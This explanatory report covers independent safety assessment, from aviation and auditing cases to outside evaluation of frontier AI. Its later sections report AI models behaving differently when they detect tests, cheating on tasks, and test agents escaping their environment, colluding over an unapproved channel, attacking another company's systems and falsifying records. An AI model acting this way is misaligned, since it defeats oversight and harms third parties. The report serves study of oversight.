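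### How much does independent checking help?

The measured benefits of independent checking are mixed. *Methodology Evaluation* (Page, 1981) compared two satellite ground-software projects that had independent checkers with two earlier projects that didn't. Among the errors found during coding and testing, the share that were requirements errors was 84% to 90% lower in the projects with checkers. But complex design errors were no less common, and the finished software had more errors in operation than usual for such projects. The projects with checkers also cost about 85% more than the earlier two.

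The experiment was small, and the checkers came from the same contractor as the developers. They were using the method for the first time, and their team averaged only about one full-time person. Page expected the method to be better value on larger projects and on flight software, where reliability matters more.

A later experiment, reported in *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), was more favourable. Two groups built software from the same requirements, but only one had an independent team. The group with the independent team found errors earlier and took substantially less time to remove them. Because there was only one group in each condition, the difference could have come from the programmers. Both experiments involved conventional software, so they are only indirect evidence about learned systems.

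The clearest benefit in Page's results was fewer misunderstood requirements, which adds to the case for bringing in an assessor early. For the satellite company, "early" would mean before it trains the model.

NASA's own figures are harder to interpret. NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* reports that the programme closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects in the 2022 financial year. That figure can't show how many the developers would have found themselves. *Rocket science and big money*, a LessWrong forum post, criticises an earlier claim that the programme had saved $1.6 billion in a year. NASA had multiplied $19 million in staff costs by a supposed return of 83 to one. Other estimates of the return range from 1.5 to 12 times the cost and use no common method.

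NASA can't always pay for the independent assessments it considers necessary. In 2014 it selected 17 projects for assessment but had money for only 13, according to its Office of Inspector General. The other four had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it.

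## How have self-certification and paid assessors performed in practice?

The experiments on software projects measured what independent checkers find when they do the work. In practice, some assessors have invented measurements or signed off reports they hadn't read, and employees who certified their own company's products have kept alarming results from the regulator. Inquiries and court cases describe several of these failures in detail, but the best evidence on their causes comes from a randomised trial with pollution auditors in India.

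### Boeing's staff as the regulator's representatives

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and all 346 people on board the two flights died. On each flight, false readings from one sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS was conventional software that engineers could read line by line, so it should have been easier to assess than a learned system.

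The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after delegating most of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing paid and supervised them, but they acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the agency's rules. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one for more than 60 representatives.

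The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for over 50 years, as other aviation authorities do, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. It was supposed to delegate routine, well-understood items and keep the new or dangerous ones. Until the rules changed in 2005, the FAA chose the representatives who acted for it, and each had a contact at the agency. Under the new rules, Boeing chose them, subject to an FAA veto, and Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the agency's specialists. Former representatives quoted in The Daily Herald's *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (2019) said the changes had removed their protection and made it easier for managers to push for shortcuts.

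A whistleblower described a direct conflict of interest to the Senate Commerce Committee. He said he had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass.

### What the FAA didn't learn about MCAS

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the project. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019) reports that the early version worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, by 0.6 degrees. The final version also worked at low speed and moved it by up to 2.5 degrees each time. Boeing's engineers decided this added no risk, because they assumed pilots would correct a malfunction within three seconds. The company didn't send the FAA a new safety assessment, and the rules didn't require one. An FAA test pilot knew about the change, but his job was to evaluate how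 the aircraft flew. The two FAA engineers responsible for the system didn't realise how far it could now move the stabiliser.

Boeing already had evidence against the three-second assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that four representatives knew about this test, and found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The committee also describes other occasions on which a representative knew of a problem or a sensitive decision:

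- In 2013, one agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it new would bring more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and the aircraft went into service with MCAS relying on one sensor.
- In 2016, one questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that the design broke no requirement.
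- In 2017, one knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors didn't work.

The committee accepts that not all of this broke the rules, since representatives had no general duty to pass on their concerns. That is a serious flaw in the rules, because the FAA couldn't draw any conclusion from Boeing's silence about a simulator test the agency didn't know about.

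Boeing also asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, hours after its managers approved the stronger version of the system. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

The FAA told Kitroeff and colleagues that its staff had spent 110,000 hours certifying the 737 Max and had flown or supported 297 test flights. That work gave little protection against the flaws in MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, because key engineers were working from an outdated description of it.

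Keeping more of the work inside the FAA might not have been enough either. Most of the FAA engineers who examined the rudder control cables wanted Boeing to redesign the system, in case fragments from a broken engine cut a cable. Their managers, who also worked for the FAA, sided with Boeing, partly because a change would have been "impractical at this late point in the program".

### How much pressure, and how much delegation?

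Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of work on the 737 MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee's report sometimes omits "of those who responded", which makes the 39% sound like a share of all 1,500 representatives. The survey shows that many of the people acting for the FAA didn't feel free to do so, but it doesn't measure how many findings were wrong, since a representative who feels pressure may still make the right decision.

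The widely quoted figure that Boeing certified 96% of its own work comes from an unnamed FAA official, who told Kitroeff and colleagues that the agency allowed this by 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites FAA data showing that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft that year. Delegation on this scale wasn't new. *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, by the US watchdog group POGO, quotes a government inspector's 2015 finding that one manufacturer approved about 90% of its own design decisions.

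These percentages are not specific to the 737 MAX, for which the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. This increase is more revealing than the 96% figure because the FAA was delegating more of the work while Boeing was changing the design. The delegated tasks included safety documents on MCAS. A simple count also gives a minor fitting the same weight as a flight-control system, so a regulator could delegate 90% of its tasks quite safely if it kept the 10% that matter most for safety.

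### Delegation after the 2020 reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new representative individually and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly. The Act forbids managers from interfering with representatives' work. Before the FAA delegates a finding on certain critical design features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

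These changes address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but Boeing still pays the representatives. In an FAA survey conducted from May to July 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. In August 2021, the head of the FAA's Boeing office wrote that the company's structure still gave ample opportunity for interference (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

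Boeing then reorganised how it manages the representatives. According to the trade publication The Air Current, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported in 2024 that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. In a later survey that Boeing commissioned, 24.1% of respondents expressed "some concern". Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* says that the number of concerns seemed to be falling. That may be right, but the surveys differed too much for 39%, 35% and 24% to show a steady decline.

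In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. That same month, the agency again began letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. When Boeing's general authority to act for the FAA came up for renewal that spring, the agency extended it for three years. Delegation therefore remains the normal arrangement in 2026, with more safeguards.

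### Breast implants and announced inspections

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its approved documents. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. Unlike Boeing, PIP had an outside assessor. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system.

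TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, who eventually went to prison, told police that his staff hid the evidence of the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes, which would have shown how little approved gel PIP was buying. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or study a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified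 body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions under which patients can claim compensation to national law. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

The duty to react to evidence has limited effect, because an assessor who visits by appointment and reads only what the manufacturer provides will seldom find evidence of a problem. Under the EU's 2017 medical device law, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

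Although PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, an assessor on a government salary would probably also have missed the gel fraud if it had announced its visits and not checked the invoices. For the invented satellite company, the equivalent fraud would be to have one version of its system assessed and fly another. An assessor could guard against this by arriving unannounced and comparing the software on the satellites with the version it had tested.

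### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the aircraft for decades.

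The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had compiled a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to find the problem, but BAE didn't find it, and he described the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE presented its results, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and it didn't tell the Ministry of Defence how many remained. The ministry's project team then rated the fire hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to give independent advice, but it signed off the work without having read BAE's reports.

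QinetiQ worked for the ministry, not for BAE, so the developer wasn't paying for a favourable opinion. QinetiQ was a separate company, had the expertise and could have obtained the reports. But its client, the project team, wanted the task finished, and almost everyone assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

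A regulator cannot tell from a signature alone whether an assessor reviewed the evidence thoroughly, or at all. It can make an inadequate review harder to hide by asking the assessor to list the documents it read, the calculations it repeated and the points on which it disagreed with the developer.

### Why disasters are a poor guide to averages

In all three cases, the developer's files already contained evidence that could have exposed the danger: Boeing's simulator result, PIP's purchase records and BAE's list of open hazards. An important common cause was that the people responsible for checking either never saw this evidence or didn't look. This supports giving assessors the right to see internal records, whoever pays them.

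The cases can't show how often assessors fail, because investigators examined them only after something had gone badly wrong. Congress doesn't hold hearings when a Boeing representative stops a bad design. In hindsight, an engineer's question about a single sensor also looks like an obvious warning, but it may have been one of thousands of questions raised during the project.

The cases don't show that delegation makes aircraft less safe on average, either. If Boeing's representatives and the FAA's own engineers were equally likely to make a mistake on any given task, Boeing's representatives would still make about 87% of the mistakes, because 79 of the 91 tasks were delegated to them. To tell whether delegation led to more mistakes, one would need to know how the FAA's engineers would have done on the same tasks.

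US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on roughly 10 million flights a year, while manufacturers were certifying most of their own work. This wider safety record is hard to reconcile with the claim that delegation usually ends in disaster. The House committee thinks the record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record also owes a lot to mature designs, good pilots and decades of lessons from earlier crashes, which a new kind of AI system wouldn't have.

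### A randomised trial in Gujarat

A randomised trial avoids this selection problem. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat for two years. Highly polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules.

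Under the old system, auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly. Many auditors seem to have kept their costs down by skipping some measurements.

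The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers chose the plant's auditor by lot.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

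The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73% of the plants, which looks less suspicious than very low readings would.

The table compares the two systems. The last row is a rough calculation from the study's figures, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

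| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

Under the old rules, about 56% of readings were actually within the limit. A favourable report raised the regulator's confidence in compliance only from 56% to 66%, a gain that hardly justifies the cost of an audit.

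The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was mainly in water pollution, and part of it came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

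The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to rule out chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those to readings just above the limit.

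The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the changes support one another. Without back-checks, auditors might have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and with back-checks alone, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

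### Evidence from other kinds of auditor

A later study of factory inspections, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and when a member of the audit team had visited the factory before. Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, so incentives were not the only factor.

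Competition between assessors can make them more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, presumably because a driver whose car failed could go elsewhere next time. A government that licenses many AI assessors to shorten waiting times should therefore be wary of letting developers choose freely among them.

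Neither study assigned auditors at random, so other differences may explain part of the results. For example, suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better factories. But both studies' findings are consistent with those of the Gujarat trial, which used a stronger method.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

An AI assessor chosen and paid by the developer has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. But those auditors had standard equipment and knew how to measure pollution, so the main task was to get them to do it and report the results truthfully. Even an honest assessor of a learned system may not know how to find its dangerous failures, and better incentives won't give the assessor a way to find them.

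Back-checks are also easier when there is a number to measure again. At the invented satellite company, a second laboratory could rerun a random 20% of the assessor's test encounters and compare the results. The assessor's opinion that the list of hazards is complete would be harder to back-check, since two competent assessors may honestly disagree. One option is to plant known faults in a test version of the system and see whether the assessor reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices.

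Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable assessors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat, and a visit took about a day. An assessor might need months to understand a satellite operator's system, while only a handful of organisations might be capable of it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years if the work takes a long time to learn. That would save effort but give the auditor and the company longer to become friendly.

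Paying for accuracy is harder still to copy. Gujarat's auditors could learn within weeks how close their readings were, but an assessor that accepts a system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a collision each year could be wrong for decades before anyone finds out. A regulator could still reward accuracy on things it can check sooner, such as whether the assessor's position-error estimates match later tracking.

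Accurate reports changed behaviour in Gujarat mainly at plants whose operators had reason to fear the regulator. Similarly, if the satellite company's regulator received an accurate report of a dangerous fault but had no power to stop the manoeuvres, the company could continue them.

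## How do outside bodies assess the most capable AI models?

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them) mostly decide which outside assessors to invite. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that only a few developers took part in outside assessments, all voluntarily. A few assessors have since gained much deeper access than ordinary users have, but the public sees only part of what they find.

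### Who does the work

METR, an American non-profit, examines whether models can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could escape human control. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for this work, but it accepts access to their models and free computing credits.

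Apollo Research, based in London, checks models for deception, such as hiding their aims or deliberately doing badly on a test. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures models' hacking skills at four levels of difficulty, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also uses simplified tasks to test whether a model could copy itself to other computers or speed up AI research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release, mainly for risks to national security.

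Specialists and commercial firms also do some of the assessments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named two evaluators besides METR: SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes three functions of third-party assessment:

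- **Confirmation:** the assessor checks the developer's own work by repeating important tests, reviewing how the developer designed them, or following the argument from the results to the conclusion.
- **Robustness:** the assessor tests the model with different methods, which may include trying to get round its safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example to design a test in a specialised field.

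The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits. An assessor may need trade secrets to repeat a test exactly, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. A review of a test's design won't catch mistakes in how staff ran it, and a review of the safety argument relies on documents that describe what the developer intended to build.

Supplementation is useful, but it isn't independent assessment, because the outsiders help to produce the developer's evidence.

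### From the public interface to the model's internals

Assessors use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for increasing access to a model. With black-box access, they send it questions and read the answers. If the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to be able to switch such filters off, even in basic audits.

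Grey-box access lets the assessor see some of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, and may allow the assessor to retrain it. Retraining can sometimes reveal an ability that a model is hiding.

Assessors may also read internal documents and interview staff. This can reveal things they couldn't learn by examining a model's weights, such as that managers overruled the safety team.

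Developers worry that outside assessors could leak secrets to rivals or criminals, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors work on the developer's premises or on monitored company laptops. They also want to stop developers from watching the assessors' tests and training the next model to pass them.

An assessor without enough access often has to ask the developer for information. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers were still developer-supplied evidence, but they made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

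### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can both report finding no serious problem even though one spent three weeks using the public interface and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such assessments. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the assessor takes on trust | When feasible |
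|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety cases, interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one assessor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
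| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections, checks on the computer hardware | That no unknown flaw exists in the encryption or the design of the checks | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, such as any that released a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

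Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit, but not an AAL-1 audit, to detect favourable results that a company has cherry-picked. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is therefore the important one for a regulator worried about a developer that reports only the best of five test campaigns. Neither level would reliably catch a company that hides evidence before the assessors arrive, as the breast-implant maker PIP did. That would take AAL-3, which they considered very difficult at the time.

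These are expectations, and no one has yet measured how often an AAL-1 audit misses a serious fault. Several of the researchers also work for assessors, including METR and Apollo, which would get more work if developers adopted the scheme. Still, the levels are a clear improvement on the word "independent" alone, because an assessor using them has to state what it took on trust.

### Three weeks with Anthropic's sabotage report

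Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In February 2026, METR reviewed a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model will act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, it might plant hidden weaknesses in software or copy itself out of the company's control.

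METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. A small team read Anthropic's full report, including five passages that the company withheld from the public. The team also saw a draft of the company's internal critique and asked more than two dozen questions. METR used its own measurements of the model, but it lists no evidence from repeating Anthropic's tests.

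METR agreed with the main conclusion of Anthropic's report that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It fully agreed with Anthropic's assessment of five of the eight routes to sabotage in the report and mostly agreed on the other three. But it had two major disagreements about the strength of the evidence.

METR doubted that Anthropic's tests for harmful aims were sensitive enough. A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it otherwise would. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, though it hadn't used identical set-ups or checks for the two models. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims.

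METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR noticed in a separate Anthropic document that three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

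The review also improved the report. Anthropic revised it in response, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

METR had to take some of Anthropic's answers on trust. For instance, Anthropic had automatically scanned training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan failed on 4% of the tasks scanned. Anthropic said its staff had done a basic check of those tasks, and this substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. Anthropic also disclosed problems with one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others.

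METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release doesn't have this evidence, which is in any case weak for rare failures.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could and couldn't establish.

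The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They spoke in some depth to nine researchers and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in its drafts that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much larger set. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a record. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name.

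They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

The report records little open disagreement with OpenAI beyond the incomplete data. But METR couldn't have challenged OpenAI's account in the report, because it hadn't seen that account before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI released its 37-page account on the same day that the 91-page outside analysis came out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

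The investigators faced several other limits:

- **The model:** they couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- **The data:** they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request what they needed. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments.
- **The scope:** they had agreed not to examine whether safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.
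- **The analysis:** there was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did, but very little about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

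### Contracts, goodwill and changing systems

Anthropic had the right to veto the sabotage review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the same right over their review of part of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic didn't use the veto either time, but a developer with a veto can allow favourable reviews to be published and block the rest, much as it can submit only its best test campaign. For the sabotage review, Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would at least have noticed if none appeared.

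By November the terms had changed, and METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

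METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions may be justified, but readers have to trust METR's judgement much as METR once had to trust the developer's. A regulator with legal access to the full report would be in a better position.

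Assessors also depend on developers' goodwill, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite them again. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR said it had been aware that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version posted on the LessWrong forum, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested making such access compulsory after serious incidents.

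Most assessments also cover a system at only one point in time. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them. Publication can also lag. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published that opinion on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

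More time and better contracts wouldn't solve everything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators who worked at OpenAI, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. This is a strong argument for publishing the evidence, since other researchers can then challenge the methods as well as the conclusion. The argument applies less to questions with an observable answer, such as how far apart two satellites passed.

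### From a model to a use

Suppose the invented satellite company had built its manoeuvre system on a general-purpose model instead of training its own. The model's supplier has a favourable report from a competent, independent assessor, and the company attaches it to its application.

The report may be correct and still provide little evidence about collisions, because the assessor asked whether the model could help make weapons, attack computer networks or escape control. The assessor probably never gave the model a conjunction warning. The Frontier Model Forum's account of third-party assessment explicitly excludes compliance with regulations, which is what the satellite regulator has to judge.

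An error rate that is acceptable in one setting can be far too high in another. Suppose the model misreads a figure in one of every 2,000 warnings. A tester of general-purpose models might consider that excellent. But if each of the fleet's 16,000 manoeuvres a year depended on one warning, the company should expect to base eight of them on a wrong figure. The regulator can't tell from a conclusion such as "very low but not negligible" whether the true rate is one in 2,000 or one in two million.

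The company would also have built a system around the model, including its instructions, the tracking data it receives, the software that turns its answers into thruster commands, and the guard that can block those commands. Brundage and colleagues warn that components that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system. For example, the model and the thruster software could each pass their own tests but fail together because the model gives distances in kilometres and the software expects metres. The regulator therefore has to assess the assembled system under the conditions it will operate in.

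A company that uses a supplier's model might be unable to give its assessor enough access, even if it is willing. The company may have only black-box access to the model, with no right to see the training data or the supplier's failed tests. The supplier might also change the model without saying exactly how. Before relying on such a model, the company would need a contract that lets its assessor see the relevant records and keeps the assessed version available.

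The supplier's report could still help the regulator decide what to test. If the supplier reports that the model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, good results on 2,000 replayed conjunctions are less reassuring, and the assessor should make the replays indistinguishable from live warnings. If the supplier reports that the model sometimes cheats, the assessor should check whether a low reported collision risk comes from a better manoeuvre or from altered inputs.

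The company in the original example trained its own system for a single task, so it wouldn't have even this report. Brundage and colleagues limit frontier AI to general-purpose systems and exclude self-driving cars, however well they drive. Their scheme would exclude a satellite system that only chooses manoeuvres for the same reason.

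## Who should choose, pay and supervise the assessors of frontier AI?

So far, developers have mostly chosen their own assessors and set the terms, but lawmakers are starting to take some of those decisions away. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large developers of frontier AI to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Members of Congress have drafted rules that go further, though none has become law.

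### Laws that rely on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both, a large developer must write and publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York.

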